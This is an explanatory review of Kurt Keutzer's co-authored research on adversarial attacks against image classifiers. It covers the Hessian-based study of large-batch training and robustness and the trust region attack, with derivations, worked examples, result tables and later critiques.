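# Kurt Keutzer's co-authored research on adversarial attacks and the robustness of neural networks

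## Background: fooling a classifier, and measuring the curvature of its loss

Kurt Keutzer is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose group works on making neural networks small, quick to train and efficient to run. He also co-authored two papers on how easily a slight, deliberate change to an image makes a trained network misclassify it. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) measures how sharply a network's training loss curves and compares this with how well the network withstands attack. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, introduces a fast attack based on a classical optimization method.

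According to SC19's *Kurt Keutzer*, a speaker biography from a supercomputing conference, Keutzer was chief technical officer of the chip-design software company Synopsys before he joined Berkeley in 1998, and by 2019 his group was using parallel computing to speed up the training and deployment of neural networks. A later profile, UXL Foundation's *Kurt Keutzer AI HPC 2022* (2022), credits him with the "Squeeze" family of networks for mobile devices, which includes SqueezeNet and SqueezeNext, and with a part in LARS and LAMB, two algorithms that cut some long training runs to minutes.

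Three co-authors appear on both papers. Zhewei Yao was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and he writes in *About Me* that Michael Mahoney advised him and that he worked very closely with Keutzer. Amir Gholami was a postdoctoral fellow under Keutzer. His SC17 biography, *Amir Gholami*, lists his subjects as large-scale training, second-order optimization and robust optimization, which closely match the topics of the two papers. Mahoney works on randomized methods for large matrix problems and has posts at UC Berkeley and the nearby national laboratory, Berkeley Lab.

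### Where speed meets robustness

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, draws a batch B of training examples, averages the gradient of the loss over them, and moves the weights θ a short way downhill:

θ ← θ − α · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇fᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in B

Here α is the step size, fᵢ is the loss on example i, and |B| is the batch size. The updates must run one after another, because each starts from the weights left by the last. But the examples within a batch are independent, so many processors can share them, and a larger batch keeps more processors busy. Yao and colleagues give this as the main reason for using large batches in their large-batch paper. However, networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data.

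Speed also matters for defence. The best-known way to harden a network is adversarial training, which means continually attacking the network during training and training it on the altered inputs. In the trust region paper, Yao and colleagues point out that the attack runs in the inner loop of training, so a slow attack slows the whole run.

### What counts as an attack, and how to score one

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe adversarial examples as inputs that lead a model to a wrong answer because of a small change chosen to be as damaging as possible. In one demonstration, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier at the time, by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

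Keutzer and his co-authors work with white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. The trust region paper acknowledges that white-box access is often not feasible in practice, but notes that some attacks made on one model also work on another. White-box attacks are still the natural choice for measuring robustness, as opposed to breaking into a particular product, because they come closest to the worst case.

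*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual measures of how small a change to an image is, two of which matter here. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it has 3,072 values, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. A change to just one value with the same L2 norm would shift that value by more than half its range. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that treats such norms as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, and add that no measure is perfect.

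There are two common ways to score an attack. The first is to fix the size of the change, ε, and report the accuracy that remains, as the large-batch paper does. The second is to find the smallest change that fools the model on each image and average its size over images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines robustness this way, dividing the L2 norm of the change by that of the image, and the trust region paper follows it.

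Either score is only as good as the attack behind it. An attack that finds a change of a certain size proves that the smallest one is no larger, and leaves open how much smaller it might be. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got an average relative change of 0.12 from a crude attack and 0.023 from their own, so the same network looked five times as robust under the weaker method. (Some of that gap is an artefact. They gave the crude attack a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.)

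### From one gradient to two hundred thousand

The crude attack in that comparison was the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss J with respect to the image x, whose true label is y, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses a linear model to explain why a crude step computed from a single gradient can fool a classifier. Suppose the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. The L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the output grows with n, and images have thousands of inputs.

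DeepFool aims for the nearest boundary between classes instead of taking a step of fixed size. Let f(x) be the logit margin: the network's raw score for the true class minus its raw score for a rival class, so that the network errs once f drops below zero. If f is linear with weight vector w, the shortest L2 route to the boundary is a perpendicular one:

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary has length f(x)/‖w‖₂. For the L-infinity norm, the smallest change is −(f(x)/‖w‖₁) · sign(w), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With several rival classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each boundary and moves the input toward the nearest one.

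A linear classifier with two inputs and weights (3, −4) shows the difference between the L2 and L-infinity norms. Suppose the margin at some input is 1. Under L2, ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.12, 0.16), which has length 1/5. Under L-infinity, ‖w‖₁ = 3 + 4 = 7, so the smallest change is (−1/7, 1/7), which moves each input by 1/7. Both changes lower the margin by 1, but neither is quite the best attack under the other norm. The L2 change moves the second input by 0.16, which is more than 1/7, and the L-infinity change has a Euclidean length of about 0.202, slightly more than 1/5. FGSM with ε = 1/7 gives the L-infinity change because it is exact for a linear two-class model.

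Real networks are not linear, so for them these formulas are only estimates. DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the margin at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final change by 1.02 so that the point crosses the boundary instead of landing on it. They acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and might miss the smallest change.

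The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack searches much harder. It minimizes the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the network gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. A constant sets the balance between these two terms. The attack rarely succeeds if the constant is too small, but if it is too large, the search goes to the easiest misclassification with little regard for the size of the change. No single value suits every image, so Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search over the constant with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. Most of these steps are probably unnecessary, since the search usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps of a round, but even a trimmed version needs thousands of gradients where FGSM needs one. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but it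 stopped none of Carlini and Wagner's.

Adversarial training brings these costs into the training run. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those with an L-infinity norm of at most ε, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network as usual, but on the attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. FGSM approximates the maximization in a single step, while Mądry and colleagues took several smaller steps, projecting the change back onto S after each.

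Both versions of adversarial training help. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on FGSM examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy against a much stronger multi-step attack. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 100 passes through it require five million attacks, which is practical if each attack takes one gradient computation but not if each takes 200,000. Much of the interest in attacks that are nearly as strong as CW comes from their need for far less computation.

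### Two Hessians, and how to measure one

Everything so far uses slopes, but the large-batch paper also uses curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of a function, describes this curvature. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. At a minimum, where the slope is zero, a move of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the function by about ½λt². With t = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 means a rise of 0.005 and an eigenvalue of 50 means a rise of 0.25. The largest eigenvalue therefore measures how sharply the function rises in the steepest direction out of the minimum.

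A network's loss depends on both its weights and its input, and it has a Hessian with respect to each. The Hessian in the weights describes how the loss, usually averaged over the training set, curves as the weights change, while the Hessian in the input describes how the loss on one image curves as its pixels change. Adversarial attacks change the pixels, not the weights, so a sharp minimum in the weights does not by itself imply that a classifier is vulnerable to them.

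Yao and colleagues make this point with a least-squares loss. With one weight θ and one input x, the loss is (θx − y)², and its second derivative is 2x² in the weight and 2θ² in the input. If the target y is 1, a model with x = 10 and θ = 0.1 fits perfectly, and its curvature is 200 in the weight and 0.02 in the input. Swapping the values of x and θ keeps the fit perfect but also swaps the curvatures. Since sharpness in the weights does not mathematically imply weakness under attack, any link between them has to be shown by experiments on actual networks.

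For a network with a million weights, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights has a trillion entries, which makes the full matrix impractical to write down. *PyHessian*, a software package by Yao, Gholami, Keutzer and Mahoney (2019), instead computes the product of the Hessian H with a vector. Let g be the gradient of the loss and v any fixed vector. Then gᵀv is a single number, and its gradient with respect to the weights is Hv. Yao and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as one more gradient.

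Power iteration needs only products of this kind. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value gradually dominates. Near a minimum, where the big eigenvalues are positive, this is also the largest eigenvalue. The estimate of it is vᵀHv, where v is the current vector. For a toy Hessian with eigenvalues 4 and 1 and a start halfway between the two eigenvectors, three iterations change the ratio of the components from 1:1 to 4:1, 16:1 and 64:1, and the estimate from 2.5 to 3.82, 3.988 and 3.9993. Convergence is much slower when the top two eigenvalues are close together. To get the next eigenvalue, one removes the direction already found and repeats the procedure.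 The large-batch paper reports the top 20.

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *Taming Curvature*, to follow curvature while training Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with billions of parameters. They start each run of the method from the vector that the previous training step produced, and need fewer than five products per step. The method is still limited, because a few top eigenvalues may not represent a loss surface with millions of dimensions, as Yao and colleagues warn in *PyHessian*.

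### Large batches and sharp minima

The large-batch paper started from a claim in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues. They argued that large batches lead training into sharp minima, where the loss rises quickly when the weights change slightly, while small batches lead to flat minima. Networks at sharp minima, they said, generalize worse, meaning that they lose more accuracy on new data. Their explanation was that a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and this noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima, whereas a large batch averages the noise away.

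They trained each of six networks twice, once with batches of 256 and once with batches of a tenth of the training data. Large batches gave lower test accuracy in all six cases, though by only 0.2 points for one handwritten-digit network. Test accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.3% for a shallow network on CIFAR-10, and from 63.1% to 57.8% for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In most cases, accuracy on the training data was almost the same for both batch sizes, so the lower test accuracy was not due to a failure to learn the training data.

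The evidence on sharpness was less direct. Keskar and colleagues thought Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation, so they used a substitute: the largest relative rise in the loss that a short search could find in a small box around the final weights. For the shallow CIFAR-10 network, this was about 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training. It is hard to attribute so wide a gap to the substitute alone, but these search results do not measure curvature directly.

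Others doubted that batch size itself was the cause. With 50,000 images, a batch of 256 gives 196 updates per pass through the data and a batch of 5,000 gives ten. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work that attributes the gap to this shortage of updates and closes it by adjusting their number, a remedy already named in the title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). Keskar and colleagues had trained every network until its loss stopped improving, which rules out stopping too early as the cause, but not a training schedule that suits small batches better.

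Keskar and colleagues also tried some remedies, including adversarial training. In preliminary tests, this training narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp.

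## Large-batch training, sharp minima and weaker robustness: the 2018 study

Keskar and colleagues had estimated sharpness with a substitute measure, but Yao and colleagues measured it directly by computing the top 20 eigenvalues of the weight Hessian for networks trained at different batch sizes. They then attacked the same networks with FGSM. Most of the networks were small. M1, with two convolutional layers, classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, while C1 and C2, with two and four convolutional layers, classified CIFAR-10. The largest was the 18-layer ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100. Unless they noted otherwise, they trained each network until the loss was 0.001 or lower, and they repeated every experiment at least three times.

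### What happened as the batch grew

These are Yao and colleagues' results for C1. The weight eigenvalue comes from the training loss, and the other columns come from test images.

| Batch size | Top eigenvalue, weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, ε = 0.02 | Norm of input gradient | Top eigenvalue, input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.68% | 30.38% | 20.41 | 200.7 |
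| 32 | 0.97 | 76.77% | 31.23% | 23.55 | 234.5 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.32% | 32.59% | 21.47 | 195.0 |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.84% | 25.20% | 13.98 | 128.1 |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.54% | 19.99% | 14.08 | 132.4 |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.25% | 12.94% | 10.42 | 100.0 |
| 1024 | 51.67 | 78.50% | 8.40% | 13.33 | 146.9 |
| 2048 | 80.18 | 77.31% | 3.77% | 18.08 | 240.2 |

From the smallest batch to the largest, the top weight eigenvalue rises about 125-fold and accuracy under attack falls from 30.38% to 3.77%. Clean accuracy barely changes, so measuring it alone would not reveal either change. Below batch size 128, the eigenvalue fluctuates between 0.64 and 0.97 and accuracy under attack rises slightly, so all of the lost robustness comes from larger batches.

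The other networks behaved similarly. For C2, going from batch 256 to 2048 raised the eigenvalue from 0.62 to 4.30 and cut accuracy under the same attack from 38% to 16%. On MNIST, going from batch 64 to 2048 raised the eigenvalue from 0.49 to 44.30, and accuracy at ε = 0.2 fell from 53% to 19%. The CIFAR-100 drop was milder, from 34.48% at batch 64 to 28.37% at batch 256. (The rows for batches 256 and 512 have identical eigenvalues and test accuracies, which looks like a copying slip, so the 512 result is best ignored.)

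One NeurIPS reviewer of the study by Yao and colleagues wanted the same tests run on datasets of at least 100,000 examples. The three datasets in the study are all smaller than that.

### Saddle points and adversarial training

Yao and colleagues tracked the gradient and the top eigenvalue throughout training and found that large-batch runs moved into regions of higher curvature, even when the batch was the whole training set. The runs did not get stuck at saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Stalling at such points was a rival explanation for the trouble with large batches. The researchers computed only 20 eigenvalues, so they could not rule out small negative ones among the rest. But they also report that one MNIST network did end at a saddle point and still had good test accuracy, which suggests that saddle points were not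 the main problem.

Adversarial training had the opposite effect to large batches. Keutzer and his co-authors trained C3, another four-layer CIFAR-10 network, normally for 100 passes through the data and then for ten more on FGSM examples. Its top eigenvalues shrank noticeably. Accuracy on FGSM images rose from 15.25% to 63.05%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.46% to 71.82%. On MNIST, five extra passes raised accuracy on FGSM images from 60.37% to 96.18% with no loss on clean ones.

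These gains are probably overstated. Yao and colleagues generated the adversarial test images from the original network, then tested the hardened networks on those same images. The 63.05% therefore measures resistance to examples made for a different model, which is an easier test than a white-box attack on the hardened network.

### Why the loss does not curve downward in the input

Yao and colleagues also proved a result about the other Hessian, the one in the input. Their Theorem 1 covers networks with convolutional or fully connected layers, ReLU activations and a cross-entropy loss. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network up to its raw scores z is a linear map plus a constant:

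z = Ax + b

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. This equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its gradient in z is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Since z is linear in x, the chain rule adds only a factor of A on each side:

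input Hessian = Aᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) A

For any vector v, the middle matrix gives

vᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)v = Σ pₖvₖ² − (Σ pₖvₖ)²

The right-hand side is the variance of a quantity that takes the value vₖ with probability pₖ. A variance is never negative, so the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The theorem holds "almost everywhere" because the second derivative does not exist at the points where a unit switches.

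The same formula limits the rank of the Hessian, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves. Yao and colleagues put the limit at the number of classes, but it is actually one lower, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has at most nine curved directions out of 3,072 at a typical image. The limit is lower because a vector with equal entries has zero variance. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) uses this property of the matrix in a later analysis of flatness.

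With two classes and p = (0.9, 0.1), the diagonal entries of the middle matrix are 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the off-diagonal entries are −0.09. Its eigenvalues are 0.18, in the direction (1, −1), and 0, in the direction (1, 1). The loss therefore curves as the two scores move apart and stays the same if both rise equally. At p = (0.99, 0.01) the larger eigenvalue is only 0.0198, so the loss is flatter when the network is more confident.

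None of this makes the loss convex. A convex function's slope never decreases along a line, but the slope of a ReLU network can drop abruptly where a unit switches. Suppose the margin between two classes is max(0, x), so the loss is log(1 + exp(−max(0, x))). The loss is constant at 0.693 for negative x. Its slope drops from 0 to −½ at x = 0, then rises back toward 0 as x increases. The second derivative is never negative where it exists, but the loss is not convex because its value at x = 0, 0.693, is greater than the average of its values at −1 and 1, 0.503.

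The reviewers disagreed about the theorem's value. One especially liked it, while another called the theoretical contribution weak because it follows from a simple fact about softmax. The second reviewer added that the softmax layer has no trainable weights, and that a network without it gives the same labels but has zero input curvature almost everywhere. Yao and colleagues responded with extra experiments on smooth activation functions, which this reviewer accepted as supporting evidence.

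### A correlation without a mechanism

Yao and colleagues found that higher weight curvature went with weaker robustness in all their networks. They warned that this need not hold in general, as their least-squares example shows. Their measurements do not support explaining the link by large batches making the loss steeper or more curved as the pixels change. When the batch size rose from 32 to 512, C1's input gradient and input curvature both fell by more than half, but its accuracy under attack also fell, from 31.23% to 12.94%. They suggested that large batches might leave the decision boundaries less stable, but did not test this.

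The derivation above offers a partial explanation for the missing correlation. The input gradient of the loss, Aᵀ(p − e_y), shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident in the right answer, however close the boundary may be. It can be large for images that the network already misclassifies. C1's average gradient was about 0.05 on training images, all of which it classified correctly, and between 10 and 24 on test images, of which it got more than a fifth wrong. The test averages probably reflect the misclassified images more than how easily the network could be fooled on the others. The logit margin divided by its own gradient, the distance that DeepFool estimates, would have been a better measure of robustness.

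### How far to trust FGSM

All the accuracies under attack in the batch-size experiments come from a single-step attack, FGSM. Yao and colleagues say that a ten-step version, FGSM-10, made no difference there, but their adversarial-training experiments give reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-10 left the original C3 network with 4.46% accuracy, against 15.25% for FGSM. On MNIST it was the weaker attack, leaving 77.27% against 60.37%. A ten-step attack with the same limit on the total change should do at least as well as a single-step one, because it could take that step and stop. The ten-step attack on MNIST was therefore badly set up, so FGSM-10's agreement with FGSM in the batch-size experiments isn't very reassuring.

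FGSM is a weak attack, but it already fools the large-batch C1 network on 96% of test images, so that network is fragile. The 30.38% accuracy for batch 16 is less certain, because a stronger attack could lower it. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a clear case of FGSM missing a weakness, in which networks in FGSM-based adversarial training keep improving against FGSM while their accuracy under PGD, the multi-step attack of Mądry and colleagues, suddenly collapses.

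Yao and colleagues also tried attacks that use the input Hessian, but most of these did worse on CIFAR-10 than plain gradient attacks. They attributed this to numerical problems caused by the Hessian's low rank. They also thought the most effective attack would move the input toward the decision boundary instead of just raising the loss.

### Batch size or learning rate?

Yao and colleagues trained all batch sizes "under the same conditions", which leaves unclear whether they also kept the learning rate (the step size α) fixed. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, took the original setting to be a starting rate of 0.01 at every batch size. A network trained with batches of 2048 gets 128 times fewer updates per pass through the data than one trained with batches of 16, and on that reading its updates are no larger.

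They reran the experiments with this setting and found the same trends, although their accuracies under attack differed. Then they scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so the rate of 0.01 for a batch of 64 would become 0.32 for a batch of 2048. With this change, clean accuracy, accuracy under both FGSM and PGD, and the top eigenvalue hardly changed with batch size. This is strong evidence that the 2018 result holds for large batches only when the learning rate is left unadjusted.

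Kamath and colleagues also found a counterexample to the curvature explanation. When they trained a small network at a fixed learning rate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, larger batches gave both higher curvature and better robustness. This is only one network, and their ε of 0.3 is a very large perturbation, but the least-squares example allows such exceptions.

A much larger experiment on clean accuracy further weakened the case against large batches in themselves. In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models and tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches harm performance on new data, and traced much of the earlier disagreement to differences in tuning and computing budgets. They also found that simple rules, such as scaling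 the learning rate with the batch size, do not work everywhere. Yao and colleagues had already run into this problem. With a scaling rule from earlier work, C1's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of chance, at batch sizes of 10,000 and above. In the same preliminary test, adversarial training raised accuracy at a batch size of 50,000 from 55.23% to 71.16%.

Shallue and colleagues did not test robustness, but two 2020 papers on adversarial training measured how batch size affects it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that, with a scaled learning rate, a batch size of 512 gave 0.88 points more accuracy under attack than 128. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that a batch size of 128 works well on CIFAR-10 and that scaling the learning rate can help at other batch sizes.

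The 2018 paper's broader claim, that optimizer settings can affect robustness without changing clean accuracy much, has held up better. Ma (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found that networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were much more robust than networks trained with methods that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam. The two groups of networks differed little in clean accuracy.

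### Why the learning rate controls sharpness

If the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − αa. When a is greater than 2/α, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot by more each time. With α = 0.01, the limit is 200. Gradient descent converges at a curvature of 150, where the factor is −0.5, and diverges at 250, where it is −1.5.

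Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that in full-batch training the top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian rises to about this limit, 2/α, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. When they cut the learning rate mid-run, the eigenvalue climbed to the new limit. The final sharpness therefore partly reflects the chosen learning rate, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that it is connected to generalization.

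Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) showed in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that, for small batches, the quantity that settles at 2/α is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. The top eigenvalue of the full loss stays below 2/α, and is lower for smaller batches. This fits the direction of the 2018 result, but perhaps not its size. In one experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the top eigenvalue was about 200 with batches of 100 and about 208 for full-batch training, a difference of 4%. In the 2018 study, C1's top eigenvalue grew 60-fold between batches of 128 and 2048.

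Differences in confidence might explain some of the rest. Cohen and colleagues observed that under cross-entropy loss the top eigenvalue usually drops late in training, because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as the margins grow. Under a stopping rule of "0.001 or better", runs can end at different losses. If the small-batch runs ended with larger margins, that alone would lower their curvature, and weight curvature would partly reflect how far training had gone.

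### Does flatness itself protect a network?

Dinh and colleagues raised an older objection to sharpness as a measure in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). They argued that one can change sharpness at will without changing what a network computes. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every output the same. But it divides the curvature in the first layer's weights by 100 and multiplies the curvature in the next layer's weights by 100.

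Yao and colleagues replied that this does not happen when the model stays the same and only the training settings change. That is a fair answer to deliberate rescaling, but training can also change the scale of the weights. C1 has batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so the overall size of the convolutional weights before it has almost no effect on the network's predictions but still affects the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. Runs with many more updates could easily end with larger weights and so look flatter.

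Later comparisons across networks have had mixed results. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found that flatter adversarially trained networks tend to be more robust, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, whereas the batch-size experiments used the loss on clean images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) concludes that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling are poor indicators of ordinary generalization across a broad set of models, although they work in some narrow settings, such as ResNets on CIFAR-10 with particular kinds of data augmentation.

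The most direct test is by Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. Their measure of the last layer's sharpness depends on the size of its weights, the size of its inputs, and Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ from Theorem 1. The true label does not appear in this matrix, so a network that assigns 99% probability to the wrong class has the same Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) as one that assigns 99% to the right class.

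In one experiment, the researchers multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the network more confident and the loss flatter, and small attacks then barely raised the loss on most images. But multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so any altered image that fooled the original network also fools the rescaled one. In another experiment, they followed a PGD attack on a ResNet-18 step by step. Sharpness peaked as the image crossed the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero once the network was confidently wrong. They concluded that flatness gives some stability around an image, but not enough to prevent misclassification.

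Walter and colleagues also derived a formula for how far an input can move before its loss rises by a given amount, but Opazo found an error in it. They left out the slope of the loss on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. Individual examples can have non-zero slopes at a minimum, even though the average slope over the training set is zero. Yao and colleagues had found such slopes at the end of training in 2018. In Opazo's counterexample, a tiny change of input raises the loss by more than 210 times what the formula allows. The omission matters in real networks too. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the missing slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term for a 0.1% change in the last layer's inputs.

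## The trust region attack of 2019 and how it fared in later tests

In the 2018 study, Keutzer and his co-authors guessed that the most effective attack would move an image toward the decision boundary instead of just raising the loss. The trust region attack, which does this, was meant to fill a gap between DeepFool, which is fast but often changes the image more than necessary, and CW, which finds small changes but is slow and sensitive to its settings.

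DeepFool overshoots because it extends the current slope of the logit margin all the way to zero. Suppose the margin is 2.0, and along the attack direction it falls at a rate of 1 for the first half unit of distance and at a rate of 3 after that. The boundary is 1.0 away, but DeepFool steps 2.0. The label has then changed, so the attack stops there. If the slope flattens instead, DeepFool falls short, which does less harm because the attack then takes another step.

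### How the attack works

Trust region methods are a classical answer to this problem. They use a simple approximation of a function only within some radius of the current point, and adjust the radius according to how well the approximation has been doing. Yao and colleagues apply the idea to the logit margin f, as follows:

1. Choose a rival class. For each class, divide the margin by the norm of its gradient, which is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary, and take the class with the smallest result. DeepFool repeats this choice at every step, but the trust region attack makes it once, at the start.
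2. Compute the gradient g of the margin at the current image, and approximate the margin as f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + g·Δ for changes Δ no larger than the radius ε.
3. Take the step that lowers this approximation most. For L2 it is Δ = −ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a predicted drop of ε‖g‖₂. For L-infinity it is Δ = −ε·sign(g), with a predicted drop of ε‖g‖₁. Clip any pixel that leaves the image's original range of values.
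4. Divide the actual drop in the margin by the predicted drop. If the ratio is above 0.9, multiply the radius by a constant η greater than 1. If it is below 0.5, divide the radius by η. Otherwise leave the radius alone. Fixed upper and lower limits keep it from growing or shrinking too far.
5. Stop if the network now misclassifies the image. If not, return to step 2.

(The printed pseudocode has two slips. It subtracts the new margin from itself when computing the ratio, and it takes a minimum where the lower limit on the radius needs a maximum. The rule above follows the paper's text.)

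In an invented L2 example, the margin is 2.0, the gradient norm is 4 and the radius is 0.1, so the predicted drop in the margin is 0.4. The margin actually falls by 0.38. The ratio of actual to predicted drop is therefore 0.95, and with η = 1.5 the radius grows to 0.15. At the new image the margin is 1.62 and the gradient norm is still 4, so the predicted drop is 0.6. The margin falls by only 0.24, a ratio of 0.4, so the radius shrinks back to 0.1. DeepFool's first step from the original image would have been 2.0/4 = 0.5, five times the first trust region step.

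Textbook trust region methods also reject a step when the ratio is very low, but this attack keeps every step, even when the prediction is poor, and changes only the size of the next one.

Yao and colleagues also tested a simpler version with a small fixed radius, which skips the ratio test. Under L-infinity, this is very close to running FGSM repeatedly, except that each step lowers the margin against one chosen class instead of raising the loss. They tuned the fixed radius by hand but did not tune the adaptive version.

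### When curvature helps

The general form of the attack adds a curvature term, ½ΔᵀHΔ, to the approximation in step 2, where H is the Hessian of the margin with respect to the input. ReLU networks don't need this term because their raw scores are piecewise linear in the input, as in the derivation of Theorem 1, so the margin has zero curvature almost everywhere. For these networks, a low ratio usually means the step has crossed points where units switch on or off.

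Yao and colleagues also tested the second-order version on two CIFAR-10 networks that use Swish, an activation function that, unlike ReLU, is smooth. They fixed the radius at 1. On an AlexNet with 76.6% clean accuracy, three second-order steps reduced accuracy to 10.73%, while three first-order steps reduced it to 12.45%. After ten steps, the figures were 0.44% and 0.46%.

This is a small gain for a lot of extra computation. Each second-order step has to solve a quadratic problem inside the radius, which Yao and colleagues do with the Lanczos algorithm, a method that repeatedly computes Hessian-vector products. They call this "significantly more expensive" but give no timings. A fourth first-order step brought the AlexNet down to 5.53%, well below what three second-order steps achieved, so the simpler attack is probably better for a fixed amount of computation.

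### The 2019 results

The experiments covered four networks on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each attack, Yao and colleagues measured the change needed to bring accuracy below 0.1%, as a percentage of the norm of the image. They reported the average over the test images and the worst case, meaning the largest change that any correctly classified image required. These are the ImageNet results under L2, with the average first and the worst case second:

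| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.20% / 4.1% | 0.14% / 4.4% | 0.17% / 3.0% | 0.15% / 2.5% |
| CW | 0.31% / 1.8% | 0.16% / 1.1% | 0.19% / 1.1% | 0.20% / 1.5% |
| Trust region, fixed radius | 0.17% / 2.5% | 0.12% / 1.2% | 0.13% / 1.5% | 0.12% / 1.3% |
| Trust region, adaptive | 0.18% / 3.3% | 0.12% / 3.8% | 0.14% / 2.3% | 0.13% / 1.7% |

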